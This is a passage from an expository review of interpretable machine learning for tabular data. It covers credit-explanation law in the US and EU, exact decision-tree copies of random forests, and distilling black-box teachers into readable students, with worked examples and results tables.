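Rudin claims in her slides that for tabular data "most machine learning methods are equally accurate, including sparse models". This is roughly true of the first two rows but clearly false of the last two. The pattern fits the noise theory from the discussion of re-arrest, since loan repayment depends on future events, while a hand's movements largely determine which gesture it is making. However, the comparison doesn't include an EBM, which might have done better than either simple model. Also, a tree that scores 0.844 on the forest data, which has more than half a million rows, could easily be too large to read.

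Elhadri and colleagues propose closing the gap with XNNTab, a neural network whose final prediction is a weighted sum of features, each labeled with a short rule. It scored 0.634 on gestures, almost level with the best black box, and 0.700 on German credit. They call it fully interpretable, but this overstates the case somewhat because a separate method finds the labels after training, and they can be incomplete. In the income data, the label for one feature (female, at most 18 years old, and working fewer than 25 hours a week) fits only 24% of the people who strongly activate it. A decision on German credit also uses 19 features on average, far more than a refused applicant would want to read.

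The newest competitors are tabular foundation models, networks pretrained on a huge number of tables, often artificial, so that they can make predictions about a new table almost immediately. Hollmann and colleagues reported in 2025 that their model, TabPFN, beat tuned boosted trees on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. A readable model that matches boosted trees may therefore no longer match the best black box. Little accuracy may be left to gain on noisy credit data, but that needs testing again whenever a stronger black box appears. A later section looks at readable students of tabular foundation models.

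Expecting no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability therefore seems reasonable for credit data like FICO's, where the columns are meaningful and the outcome is noisy, but it is a poor expectation for tables of sensor readings or map measurements. Even in credit, a gap of half a percentage point may matter to a lender, because a bank that decides a million applications a year would make 5,000 more mistakes. Rudin's proposed ban on black boxes that are no more accurate than a readable model would need a threshold for how close counts as equal.

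### What American lenders must tell applicants

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to give refused applicants a statement of reasons or tell them they can ask for one. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers. The reasons must be specific, so a bank can't just say the applicant's score was too low.

The CFPB's official interpretation adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender has to disclose the principal reasons, even those the applicant might find puzzling. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough. The interpretation sets no fixed number of reasons but describes more than four as unlikely to help.

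Regulation B comes with sample forms that list common reasons. According to its notes on these forms, which CustomsMobile reproduced in August 2026, a lender can't tick the closest reason on the list if that wasn't the reason it used. For example, a lender that ignores references from finance companies should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

The CFPB published two circulars applying these rules to complicated models. The first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (CFPB, 2022), said that lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithm is too complex for them to identify the reasons easily. It added in a footnote that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible with less interpretable models. When it released the second circular, on the sample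 forms, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders using AI could not rely on the forms' reasons unless these reflected the actual reason for a refusal.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among the documents it withdrew on 12 May 2025. According to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the Bureau said the withdrawals were "not necessarily final" but that it should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime. The withdrawal did not change the Act, Regulation B or the official interpretation, which already required accurate reasons. The Bureau has withdrawn its explicit statement that complexity does not excuse inaccurate reasons, and lenders may expect less enforcement from it, but applicants can still sue under the Act.

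Some states are adding their own rules. A Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 will require banks to tell customers when AI contributes to a decision about them, as Crosman (2026) explains in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. Banks will also have to show customers all the data that the AI used to refuse them a loan, and let them correct any errors in it. A complete list of data could show that a model had used account age, but not whether account age was the reason for the refusal.

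### What European law requires

The European Union's main rule is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people subject to certain fully automated decisions ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice explained what this phrase means on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's finances as too weak.

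The Court held that such a person is entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that telling the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result might be sufficient.

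This goes beyond the American rule in one respect, because a bare list of factors such as "length of residence" probably wouldn't explain the procedure. But the person has to ask for the explanation, and the right is clearest when no human really made the decision. Lenders can't always avoid the duty by having a human make the final decision, because under an earlier judgment, *SCHUFA* (2023), a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

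The Court also held that a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. A company therefore can't refuse simply by saying that its model is confidential. The requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied" partly answers Rudin's complaint that the GDPR doesn't clearly require accurate explanations, since a description of a different procedure would hardly meet it.

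Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right. When a decision relies on certain high-risk AI systems and significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, that person can ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This covers most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it, so in lending it should matter most when a loan officer makes the final decision with the help of a score.

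The Act's rules on such systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review, reported that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and that those for credit scoring would now apply from 2 December 2027. It is less clear whether the amendment also delays Article 86, which is in a different chapter but depends on the same definition of high risk.

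### One refused loan

Suppose Nadia applies for a bank loan and the bank's black-box model rejects her application. The bank has trained a small decision tree to imitate the black box, and it takes its reasons for rejections from the tree. The tree matches the black box on 95% of past applicants. It also rejects Nadia, because she is using 80% of her credit limit and the tree's cut-off is 70%. The bank therefore tells her in its notice that her debts are too high.

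Later an engineer runs the black box on altered copies of Nadia's application. Cutting her debt to 20% of her limit makes no difference. Raising the average age of her accounts from 30 months to 80 gets the loan approved. The tree used debt because most of the bank's applicants with young accounts also owe a lot.

This notice does not comply with the American rule. If the black box doesn't use debt, the notice names a factor that the bank never considered. If debt is one of many inputs but hardly affected the score, the notice still omits the principal reason. Regulation B excuses some inadvertent errors, such as clerical ones, but a bank that chose the tree knowing it was only an approximation would probably struggle to use that defence. The withdrawal of the circulars doesn't change this reasoning.

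If the refusal was automated, the notice would also fail as an answer to a GDPR request, because it describes the tree's procedure when the bank applied the black box's. The kind of explanation the Court suggested would make the mistake worse, because the tree implies that Nadia would have got the loan if she had been using less than 70% of her limit. Under Article 86, account age would surely be a main element of the decision, so an explanation that left it out would not be meaningful, though the article doesn't set out an explicit test of accuracy.

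These rules don't require the bank to give up its black box. It could use the tree to find possible reasons and check each one by running the black box on altered applications, as the engineer did. It could then name account age in the American notice and tell a European applicant roughly how old the accounts would have had to be. This check is simple when one factor decides the result, but it is harder for an applicant like Demo 1, because no single change would have reversed the result and the bank has to decide which combinations to test.

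If the bank switches off the black box and lets the tree decide, Nadia gets the same notice, but this time it is true. Under American law, the reasons given must be factors the lender considered or scored, and the tree scored her debt. It doesn't matter that the tree learned its cut-off by imitating a model that relied on account age. In Europe, the bank would still have to explain the tree's procedure in plain language, since publishing the tree might not be enough, but it could truthfully say that Nadia would have qualified at 70%. It could give the same answer under Article 86, along with an explanation of whether a loan officer had any influence on the decision.

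Even with a readable model, American lenders have to choose how to select the principal reasons, and they can do so in several ways, such as comparing an applicant's points with the average. Demo 1 got slightly more points for late payments than for account age, so late payments are the main reason if the lender ranks by points alone. But if the average applicant got 1.5 points for late payments and 1.0 for account age, Demo 1 would be 0.47 above average on the first and 0.95 above on the second, and account age would become the main reason. Both answers describe the calculation correctly, so a bank should choose one method in advance and apply it to everybody.

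The change of model also affects who gets a loan. If Nadia pays off enough debt, the tree will approve her, whereas the black box would still refuse her because her accounts are new. If account age predicts default better than debt does, the bank will lose money on borrowers like her. Before switching, the bank would need to test the tree on past loans where it already knows whether the borrower repaid.

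## Decision trees that copy a random forest exactly

The tree that produced a false reason for Nadia's rejection matched the bank's black box on 95% of past applicants. A tree that matched it on every possible application couldn't have made that mistake. Like the black box, it would still have rejected her if she had paid off her debts, but would have approved her if her accounts had been older.

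Vidal and Schiffer's *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* presents a way to replace a random forest, which outputs the majority vote of many decision trees, with a single tree. The goal is the smallest tree that gives the same output as the forest on every possible input, including combinations of facts that no real person has. Size can mean the number of leaves, the endpoints where a tree gives its answer, or the depth, the largest number of questions on any path.

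### Cells, regions and the search for the smallest tree

A single decision tree can always copy a random forest exactly. One way to build it is to attach the forest's second tree to every leaf of the first, the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. Each path then runs through every tree in the forest, so its final leaf can output the majority vote. But ten trees with eight leaves each could produce $8^{10}$ leaves, over a billion, so the difficulty is finding a smaller copy.

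Suppose the clinic has a forest of three trees. Each asks one question and votes "miss" if the answer is yes:

- Did the patient book more than 30 days ahead?
- Did the patient book more than 60 days ahead?
- Is the patient under 25?

These thresholds divide all possible patients into six cells. Every question has the same answer for all patients in a cell, so the forest gives them the same output.

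| | Up to 30 days | 31 to 60 days | Over 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | attend | miss | miss |
| 25 or over | attend | attend | miss |

A region is any rectangular block of cells, from a single cell to the whole table. If the forest uses $h_j$ different thresholds on feature $j$, then

$$\text{cells} = \prod_j (h_j+1), \qquad \text{regions} = \prod_j \frac{(h_j+1)(h_j+2)}{2}.$$

The clinic's table has 18 regions. The algorithm uses dynamic programming, which solves a problem by solving smaller versions of it and storing the answers. To find the smallest depth for a region, it works as follows:

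1. If every cell in the region has the same output, the depth is 0.
2. Otherwise, try the thresholds that cut the region in two.
3. For each cut, find the smallest depth for both parts, take the larger, and add one for the question just asked.
4. Store the lowest result.

In symbols, a region $R$ with mixed outputs has depth

$$\Phi(R) = 1 + \min_{\text{cuts}} \max\{\Phi(R_{\text{left}}), \Phi(R_{\text{right}})\}.$$

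To minimise leaves instead, the algorithm counts a uniform region as one leaf and adds the leaves of the two parts.

If the first split of the clinic's table is by age, each row needs only one more split, so the tree has depth 2. A first split at 60 days settles the last column, but the other four cells need two more splits, so the depth is 3. Starting at 30 days also gives a depth of 3. The best tree therefore splits on age first. It predicts "miss" for people under 25 who booked more than 30 days ahead, and for people 25 or older who booked more than 60 days ahead. It has four leaves, while the forest has six, and it is easier to follow.

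The algorithm needs shortcuts to handle larger forests. A forest with seven thresholds on each of nine features has 134 million cells and about 100 trillion regions. One shortcut uses the fact that the shallowest tree for a region must be at least as deep as the shallowest tree for any part of it. The algorithm can therefore stop searching a region once it finds a tree no deeper than the minimum depth it has already found for one of the region's parts.

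### Why exact agreement is hard to check

Finding the smallest tree that copies a forest exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists expect none exists. Even checking whether a given tree matches a forest on every input is NP-hard.

The proof starts from a well-known hard problem, which is to decide whether any choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes all its clauses hold at once. A clause is a condition such as "a or b or not c". A formula with $k$ clauses can be turned into a forest with one tree for each clause, which votes yes when the clause holds, plus $k-1$ trees that always vote no. Yes wins only if all $k$ clause trees vote for it, so the forest outputs "no" on every input exactly when nothing satisfies the formula. A method that could always check quickly whether a tree with the single leaf "no" copies such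 a forest would therefore also solve the original problem quickly.

A single disagreement refutes a claim of exact agreement, but testing can't easily confirm the claim. If a tree and a forest with 134 million cells differ in only one cell, a test on 10,000 cells chosen at random has less than one chance in 10,000 of finding that cell. A proof requires the forest's thresholds, so an outsider who can only submit queries can't certify a copy. Vidal and Ferry point out that comparing two single trees is much easier, because a program can go through their leaves.

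### Results on six datasets

Vidal and Schiffer chose six datasets on which a forest of ten trees was significantly better than one tree grown by a standard method. They limited the forest's trees to a depth of three, so each had at most eight leaves. For each dataset they trained ten forests, holding back a different tenth of the data for testing each time. The table gives averages for the version of the algorithm that minimises the number of leaves. The exact tree always has the same accuracy as the forest, so the table doesn't list its accuracy separately.

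| Dataset | Leaves in forest | Leaves in smallest exact tree | Leaves after pruning | Forest accuracy | Accuracy after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 46.7 | 37.1 | 11.4 | 66.0% | 66.0% |
| FICO | 47.3 | 39.2 | 12.0 | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| HTRU2 (pulsars) | 42.6 | 11.9 | 6.4 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Diabetes | 53.7 | 169.7 | 30.7 | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| Seeds | 55.7 | 214.6 | 14.2 | 79.0% | 79.0% |
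| Breast cancer | 61.1 | 890.1 | 23.1 | 95.3% | 94.3% |

On the COMPAS and FICO data, the exact tree has fewer leaves on average than the forest it copies. That is encouraging, but a tree with 37 leaves is still a lot to read, and trees that use an ensemble only as a guide can be much smaller. The smallest exact tree for COMPAS also varied from 10 leaves to 105, depending on which tenth of the data Vidal and Schiffer held back.

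The breast cancer tree is far too large to read. It has more leaves than the dataset has cases (683), so many leaves cover combinations of measurements that no case had. The algorithm proves that no smaller tree copies the forest exactly.

### What pruning gives up

Vidal and Schiffer remove many of these leaves by pruning. Working from the bottom of the tree upwards, they check whether each question has at least one training case on each side. If one side has none, they delete the question and keep the other branch. This cuts the breast cancer tree from 890 leaves to 23.

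The pruned tree still gives the forest's output for every training case, but it may differ from the forest in parts of the table that contain no training cases. Some of these differences are harmless because the cases are impossible, such as Vidal and Schiffer's example of a pregnant man. Other empty parts describe people who are merely rare, and the pruning step can't distinguish them from the impossible cases.

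The pruned breast cancer tree was 94.3% accurate on the test cases, compared with 95.3% for the forest, so by the inequality from the first section the two disagreed on at least 1% of those cases. The diabetes tree disagreed with its forest on at least 0.5%, but was slightly more accurate as a result.

Pruning can also change the reasons for a prediction by removing a feature that the forest uses. Suppose the clinic's forest predicts "miss" only for patients who live north of the river and have a long journey. An exact tree has to test both conditions. If every northern patient in the training data has a long journey, no training data reaches one branch of the journey test, so pruning deletes the test. The pruned tree then predicts "miss" based only on where patients live. When the new bus line shortens the northern patients' journeys, the forest will stop predicting "miss" for them, but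 the pruned tree won't. The pruned tree can't use a feature that the forest ignores, because all its thresholds come from the forest.

None of this has to be a serious problem if the tree replaces the forest. The pruned COMPAS tree has about 11 leaves and was as accurate as the forest on held-out data. But if the tree is used as a surrogate to explain the forest's decisions, a person with an unusual record could get an explanation of a decision the forest didn't make.

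### Exact trees with different reasons

Even without pruning, several trees may copy a forest exactly. The clinic's forest has another four-leaf copy, which splits first on whether the patient booked more than 60 days ahead. For a 22-year-old who booked 70 days ahead, the tree that starts with age gives the reason "under 25 and booked more than 30 days ahead", while the other gives "booked more than 60 days ahead". Both are true of the forest in that it predicts "miss" for everyone who fits either description. But the first suggests that age affected this patient's prediction, when a 40-year-old who booked equally far ahead would have got the same one.

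Different trees often compute the same function. In *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence* (2026), a paper from Rudin's group, McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues collected all the near-optimal trees of depth three or less for the COMPAS data. They found 12,785 trees on average, but only 641 different functions. The clinic can use an exact tree to predict reliably what the forest would do if a patient's details changed. The order of the tree's questions, or the path a patient takes through it, is a much less reliable guide to which details made the difference.

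### A majority vote that no small tree can copy

Even a very simple random forest can require an enormous decision tree to copy it exactly. For example, a forest could have one tree for each of 21 separate yes/no questions about a patient, and predict "miss" if at least 11 of the answers are yes.

With only three questions, a tree can copy the majority vote by asking two of them and then asking the third if the answers differ. That takes six leaves. In general, let the number of questions be $n = 2k-1$, so that $k$ answers make a majority. We can work out the fewest leaves an exact tree could have:

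1. The path to any "miss" leaf must include at least $k$ yes answers. Otherwise the questions not yet asked could all turn out to be no, and the majority would go the other way.
2. Consider the patients with exactly $k$ yes answers. When one of them reaches a "miss" leaf, the path has already found all of that patient's yes answers.
3. Two such patients with different answers therefore can't share a leaf. There are $\binom{2k-1}{k}$ possible sets of $k$ yes answers, so the tree needs at least that many "miss" leaves.
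4. The same argument applies to "attend" leaves, which doubles the total:

$$2\binom{2k-1}{k} = \binom{2k}{k}.$$

A tree that goes through the questions in order and stops once one side has $k$ answers has exactly this many leaves, so it is the smallest possible.

| Questions | Leaves in forest | Leaves in smallest exact tree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 11 | 22 | 924 |
| 21 | 42 | 705,432 |

*On Computing Optimal Tree Ensembles* (Komusiewicz, Kunz and colleagues, 2023) uses a more general form of this argument to prove that an exact tree can be exponentially larger than the ensemble it copies. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) gives a shorter proof with a lower minimum, which is still 1,024 "miss" leaves for 21 questions.

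The problem comes from requiring a single tree. Akutsu, Melkman and Takasu (2023) show in *On the Trade-off between the Number of Nodes and the Number of Trees* that a forest with two fewer trees can still compute the majority, and the size of each tree then grows only about as fast as $n^2$. A decision diagram, a kind of tree whose branches can rejoin, also avoids this problem. Vidal and Ferry note that such diagrams can express counting rules compactly. To copy the checklist, a diagram only has to track the number of yes and no answers so far, so 121 question boxes are enough.

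The simplest description is still "at least 11 of 21", or a points score that gives one point for each yes. Here the teacher is easier to read than the student that copies it exactly. The huge tree can still be used for a single patient, since no path has more than 21 questions, but nobody could read all of it to learn the clinic's policy.

### What becomes of the dilemma

Rudin's dilemma (a readable explanation is either wrong somewhere or good enough to replace the black box) still holds in the checklist example, because nobody can read a tree with 705,432 leaves. The tree matches the forest perfectly, so it could replace the forest for computing answers only, but the clinic would then be replacing a rule that everyone understands with one that nobody can read.

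The COMPAS and FICO data give some support to the second half of the dilemma. The exact tree is usually smaller than the forest and cannot be less accurate, so the owner has little reason to keep the forest for its yes/no predictions.

Neither the breast cancer forest nor the smallest tree that copies it exactly is readable, so any tree small enough to read must disagree with the forest on some possible input. Every readable tree for this forest therefore falls under the first half of the dilemma. A readable copy could still exist in another form, as the points score for the checklist shows. The result also doesn't show that doctors need the forest, since a pruned tree with 23 leaves came within one percentage point of its accuracy.

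### Exact copies since 2020

The original algorithm took about a tenth of a second to find the smallest exact tree for a COMPAS forest, but 23 minutes for a breast cancer forest, because the time grows exponentially with the number of features. Vidal and Schiffer also offer a faster version that guarantees exact agreement but not the smallest size. It samples 1,000 cells in a region and picks a threshold that separates their outputs well. If all the sampled cells have the same output, an optimisation program either proves that the whole region does too or finds an exception. This version took about a second on the breast cancer forests and under a minute on a dataset with 50 features and over 130,000 cases. The breast cancer trees had 48% more leaves, which makes them even harder to read.

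In *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability*, Di Teodoro, Monaci and Palagi (2024) give up exactness to keep the student small. They fix its depth, then search for the tree that best matches the forest on the training data. To make up for the limited depth, each question can use a weighted sum of several features, which makes the questions harder to read.

Other researchers have kept the guarantee of identical outputs but produce a smaller ensemble instead of a single tree. *Free Lunch in the Forest* (2024) describes a way to discard some of an ensemble's trees and reweight the rest without changing any output. The method first finds weights that preserve the outputs on a limited set of inputs. It then searches for an input on which the old and new ensembles give different outputs, adds that input to the set, and repeats the process. When the search proves that no such input exists,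 the smaller ensemble is an exact copy.

In *PACE*, Akkerman, Guyard and colleagues (2026) made the search for disagreements much faster, mainly by accepting any disagreement instead of looking for the largest. With a 20-hour limit, they proved exact agreement for reweighted forests of 100 trees on all 11 of their datasets, and for forests of 200 trees on 10 of them. The trees were five or seven questions deep. The result is still a forest rather than a single tree, but it is a large advance on ten trees of depth three.

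Their FICO results show that an exact copy can need many more trees than a nearly exact one. A forest of 100 trees, each two questions deep, shrank only to 58 trees when the copy had to agree with it on every input. When they exempted inputs on which the forest's winning answer had only a narrow lead, three trees were enough. Akkerman and colleagues argue that equally accurate models often disagree about such cases anyway, so copying the forest there may only preserve an arbitrary choice. This is a good argument if the copy will replace the forest, but not if it is a surrogate meant to explain the forest's decisions, because the exempted cases include borrowers whom the forest only just refused, and they have good reason to want an explanation.

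Most of this work preserves only the final yes or no, but the method of McTavish and colleagues also preserves the predicted probabilities. It rewrites each tree in its smallest equivalent form and merges duplicates. They applied it to boosted ensembles of 100 trees of depth three, and it took under a second. It removed about 80% of the leaves on the COMPAS data but only 22% on FICO. If every FICO tree started with the full eight leaves, about 620 of the 800 would remain.

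## Students that use a black box as a guide

An exact copy of a random forest repeats all of the forest's mistakes. Someone who only wants to replace the forest can judge the student by how well it predicts the true outcomes rather than by how closely it matches the forest. The black box can still help them build the student, for instance by narrowing down which questions to ask about a defendant or which past cases to compare with a new one.

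### Accurate students that disagree with their teachers

Stanton and colleagues, whose work on fidelity is discussed in the first section, ran image experiments in which student and teacher had the same design, so a perfect match was possible in principle. In the easy experiment, they trained a small teacher network on only 200 handwritten digits, which left it about 85% accurate. They then trained students on its outputs for 60,000 digits and up to 698,000 other handwritten characters. With enough images, the students agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test cases and were no more accurate than it was.

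The harder experiment, described in the first section, used photographs in 100 categories. Extra synthetic images made the students more faithful to their teacher but less accurate, and agreement still stayed far below 99%. Students trained on fewer images were more accurate than the teacher, which was possible only because they imitated it imperfectly.

Students that learned from the teacher's outputs on its own training images were more accurate, but less faithful to the teacher, than students that learned from its outputs on images it had never seen. This is probably because a teacher's outputs on its own training images are close to the true labels, so they reveal little about the mistakes it makes on other images.

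Language models show a similar pattern. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) distilled larger models into students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 19 reasoning and instruction-following tasks. Compared with ordinary training on the same tasks, distillation improved mathematics performance by 10.4% for the smallest Qwen model but by only 0.2% for the 7-billion-parameter one. In mathematics, they found no statistically significant correlation between students' performance and how often their final answers matched the teacher's. Students that performed well also often failed to reproduce the teacher's reasoning.

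This evidence is weaker than it may sound. Ramesh and colleagues compared the reasoning with a score that counts overlapping strings of words, so a student that explained the same steps in different words would look unfaithful. The lack of a significant correlation also doesn't prove there is no connection. The teacher did matter in some ways, since one that had not been trained for the task could reduce a student's performance by up to 40%.

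None of these students was readable. Another problem is that a small, readable student trained only on its teacher's outputs may use one of its few rules to copy a quirk of the teacher that is unrelated to the true outcomes.

### An ensemble that speeds up the search for a tree

The search for the best small decision tree is slow partly because numerical columns allow so many possible questions. FICO's 23 columns yield 1,917 yes/no questions of the form "is the external risk estimate at most 63?", and a Dutch dataset on reoffending has only nine columns but 53,890 questions. In their 2021 paper with Rudin, McTavish and colleagues first train a boosted ensemble, which is quick, and then use it to shorten the search in three ways:

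1. **Thresholds.** They list the thresholds that the ensemble uses, remove the least important one and retrain the ensemble. They repeat this until its accuracy on the training data drops. The tree search then considers only the thresholds that are left.
2. **Depth.** They limit how many questions the tree can ask about one case. The size of the ensemble gives a rough guide to the limit, but in their experiments they mostly set it between two and five.
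3. **Error bounds.** They assume that no part of the tree will make fewer mistakes on a group of cases than the ensemble does. The search can stop working on a group once it has matched the ensemble there, and can skip splits that look too poor even under this assumption.

Suppose there are 5,500 training cases and each leaf adds a penalty of $\lambda = 0.001$, which is equivalent to 5.5 mistakes. The ensemble misclassifies 60 defendants in some group, while a single leaf would misclassify 64. Splitting the group would add at least one leaf and, on the assumption above, avoid at most four mistakes. The search therefore accepts the single leaf and does not try to split the group.

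The tree learns from the true outcomes throughout, so the ensemble affects only which trees the search considers and when it stops. If the ensemble misclassifies people whom the best tree would have classified correctly, the search may return a worse tree. McTavish and colleagues lost accuracy when they deliberately used a poor ensemble.

They also prove a guarantee. Take any tree that makes the same predictions as the simplified ensemble on the training data. If the depth limit is loose enough to allow that tree, the search will return one whose size-penalised error is at least as low. It follows that

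$$\text{tree's error} - \text{ensemble's error} \le \lambda \times (\text{leaves in the copy} - \text{leaves in the tree}),$$

with both errors measured on the training data. If the smallest copy has 40 leaves and the search returns a tree with nine, the tree's error can be at most 3.1 percentage points higher. With a copy as large as the 890-leaf breast cancer tree from the previous section, the limit would be 88 points, which is useless. A depth limit of five allows only 32 leaves, so in practice the guarantee may often not apply at all.

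The experimental results are more persuasive. Of the trees mentioned under credit scoring, the one with seven leaves predicted re-arrest with 68.9% accuracy and took 0.5 seconds to find, and the one with nine leaves reached 69.6% and took 35 seconds. Both accuracies come from the same test split, one of five. Across all five splits, trees found with the ensemble's thresholds averaged about 68% accuracy. Without any guidance from the ensemble, the search did not finish within the 30-minute limit, and the best trees it had found by then averaged 65.7%.

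Across the datasets, the three shortcuts typically made the search 10 to 100 times faster. The resulting trees usually offered a better combination of size and accuracy than exact copies of a random forest made with Vidal and Schiffer's method. After the search, a county could delete the ensemble and print the tree on a card.

### Logic networks and additive models

Other methods also use the teacher only during training. Suh and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, distil an ordinary neural network into one built from operations such as AND and OR. The student turns each measurement into yes/no conditions, combines them, and counts how many of the resulting conditions support each answer. Such networks are hard to train because the error signal fades as it passes back through the layers. Suh and Jha hoped the teacher's probabilities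 would give the student more information than the labels alone, so they trained students on a weighted mixture of both.

They tried four versions of the method on 20 datasets. Their main version tuned the student's design and the weight given to the teacher together. The table gives balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies within each class) for five of the datasets and for all 20 together. The averages can be calculated from the published results.

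| Dataset | Teacher | Student without teacher | Main version | Best of four versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver disease | 79.3% | 59.4% | 64.0% | 74.9% |
| Heart disease | 83.8% | 79.7% | 79.7% | 86.6% |
| COMPAS | 68.9% | 66.3% | 66.0% | 68.4% |
| Heart failure | 73.3% | 67.0% | 59.9% | 72.6% |
| Stroke | 94.9% | 77.3% | 73.7% | 75.4% |
| Average of all 20 | 85.5% | 76.9% | 77.1% | 79.9% |

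Suh and Jha picked the best of four versions for each dataset after seeing the test results. The results they emphasise, improvements of up to 15 percentage points and two datasets on which a student beat its teacher, come from this selection. The main version did worse on eight datasets than a student trained without a teacher, and on average it closed almost none of the gap between student and teacher. A teacher can clearly help, but anyone using this method should also train a student without one and compare the two on new cases.

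Some students are also easier to read than others. One that predicts hepatitis C uses only four measurements, and Suh and Jha trace its diagnosis of one patient to three of them. The count was eight for "disease" and seven for "healthy", so a doctor would also want to see the conditions that favored "healthy". Some other students need more than 1,000 operations, too many to follow.

Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, rely on the teacher for much less. An additive model's separate curves can't express, for example, that a long wait makes patients miss an appointment only if they haven't confirmed it. Adding terms for such combinations helps, but each term makes the model harder to read, so someone has to decide which few to include.

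They fit TabPFN, the foundation model for tables mentioned under credit scoring, and apply a post-hoc explanation method to its prediction for each case. They then count how often each combination of inputs appears in the explanations and use the most frequent ones as terms in an explainable boosting machine (EBM), which learns its curves from the true outcomes. If the explanations of TabPFN are wrong, the EBM may include a useless term and lose some accuracy, but it will still show accurately how it makes its own predictions.

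Jia and colleagues tested this on 79 small datasets, all with fewer than 2,000 rows and ten columns. On average, the combinations chosen with TabPFN gave better EBMs than those chosen by the standard EBM method. In a comparison of six kinds of model on numerical outcomes, TabPFN had the best average rank at 1.63, followed by the EBM with four added combinations at 2.26 and boosted trees at 3.30. Ranks don't show how large the differences in accuracy were. Some of the combinations involve three inputs, which are much harder to chart than two.

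### A new linear model for every case

A single tree or additive model has to work for every case. *Interpretable AI with local distillation* (Craig, Huang and Panigrahi, 2026) instead fits a separate linear model for each new case. A smooth curve is almost straight over a small enough range, so a linear model that would be too crude for the whole dataset may be accurate for cases similar to the new one. Deciding which cases count as similar is difficult, and the paper uses the teacher to do it.

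Let $t(x)$ be the teacher's prediction for a case $x$, and let $x^*$ be the new case. The method works as follows:

1. Fit one linear model to all the training data, using the lasso, a penalty that sets many of the weights to exactly zero. Estimate by cross-validation how large its error is compared with the teacher's, and call this ratio $\mu$. If $\mu$ is 1 or less, the teacher is no better, so use the global linear model for every case and stop.
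2. Otherwise, run the teacher on the new case. Give each training case $j$ a weight $w_j$ that is larger the closer the teacher's predictions for the two cases are:

$$w_j \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(t(x_j)-t(x^*))^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the teacher's predictions and the weights add up to 1.

3. Fit a new linear model with weights $\beta$ by minimising

$$\tfrac12\sum_j w_j\,(y_j - x_j\cdot\beta)^2 + \frac{\mu}{2\sqrt{n}}\,(t(x^*) - x^*\cdot\beta)^2 + \text{lasso penalty}.$$

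4. Use this linear model alone to predict the outcome.

The model learns mainly from the true outcomes $y_j$. The middle term, the anchor, pulls the model towards the teacher's prediction for the new case. The effective number of training cases is $n = 1/\sum_j w_j^2$, and the anchor gets stronger when $n$ is small or when the teacher is much better than the global model.

Craig and colleagues illustrate the method by predicting the fuel economy of cars from eight features, such as weight and number of cylinders, with TabPFN as the teacher. They trained on 235 cars and tested on 157. In cross-validation, the squared error was 12.81 for the global linear model and 6.31 for TabPFN, so $\mu$ was 2.03. For a typical test car, $n$ was 141, so the anchor's weight was $2.03/\sqrt{141}$, or about 0.17. TabPFN's prediction for that car therefore counted about a sixth as much as all 235 training cars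 together.

| Model | Squared error on test cars | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear model | 10.81 | 3.3 miles per gallon |
| TabPFN (teacher) | 5.25 | 2.3 miles per gallon |
| Local linear models | 5.59 | 2.4 miles per gallon |

The local models recovered 94% of the teacher's advantage over the global model. They also used different facts for different cars. The number of cylinders helped to predict fuel economy among the least efficient cars but not among the most efficient. The global model did not use it.

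To check how stable a local model is, Craig and colleagues refit it many times with a little random noise added to the objective. For one mid-range car, weight and model year stayed in the model every time, but horsepower dropped out in 30% of the refits, so a reader should be cautious about treating horsepower as a reason for that car's prediction.

The local models were more accurate than the global one on all 17 datasets with numerical outcomes. They recovered between 72% and 104% of TabPFN's advantage, and the median was again 94%. Craig and colleagues compared them with linear models and other local methods but not with an EBM, so a single readable model might have done as well on some of these datasets.

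### Whether the black box has gone

Craig and colleagues cite Rudin and want predictions to be "transparent by construction". Their method, local distillation, fits a linear model around each case, as LIME does, but uses that model rather than the black box to make the prediction. This avoids one weakness of LIME, because the explanation can never differ from the prediction.

But local distillation still needs the black box. It has to run the teacher on each new car to determine which training cars to count and where to put the anchor, and without that step there is no linear model to read. A bank that adopts this method therefore has to keep its black box running for as long as it makes loans, whereas a county that adopts a small tree can delete the ensemble that helped to find it.

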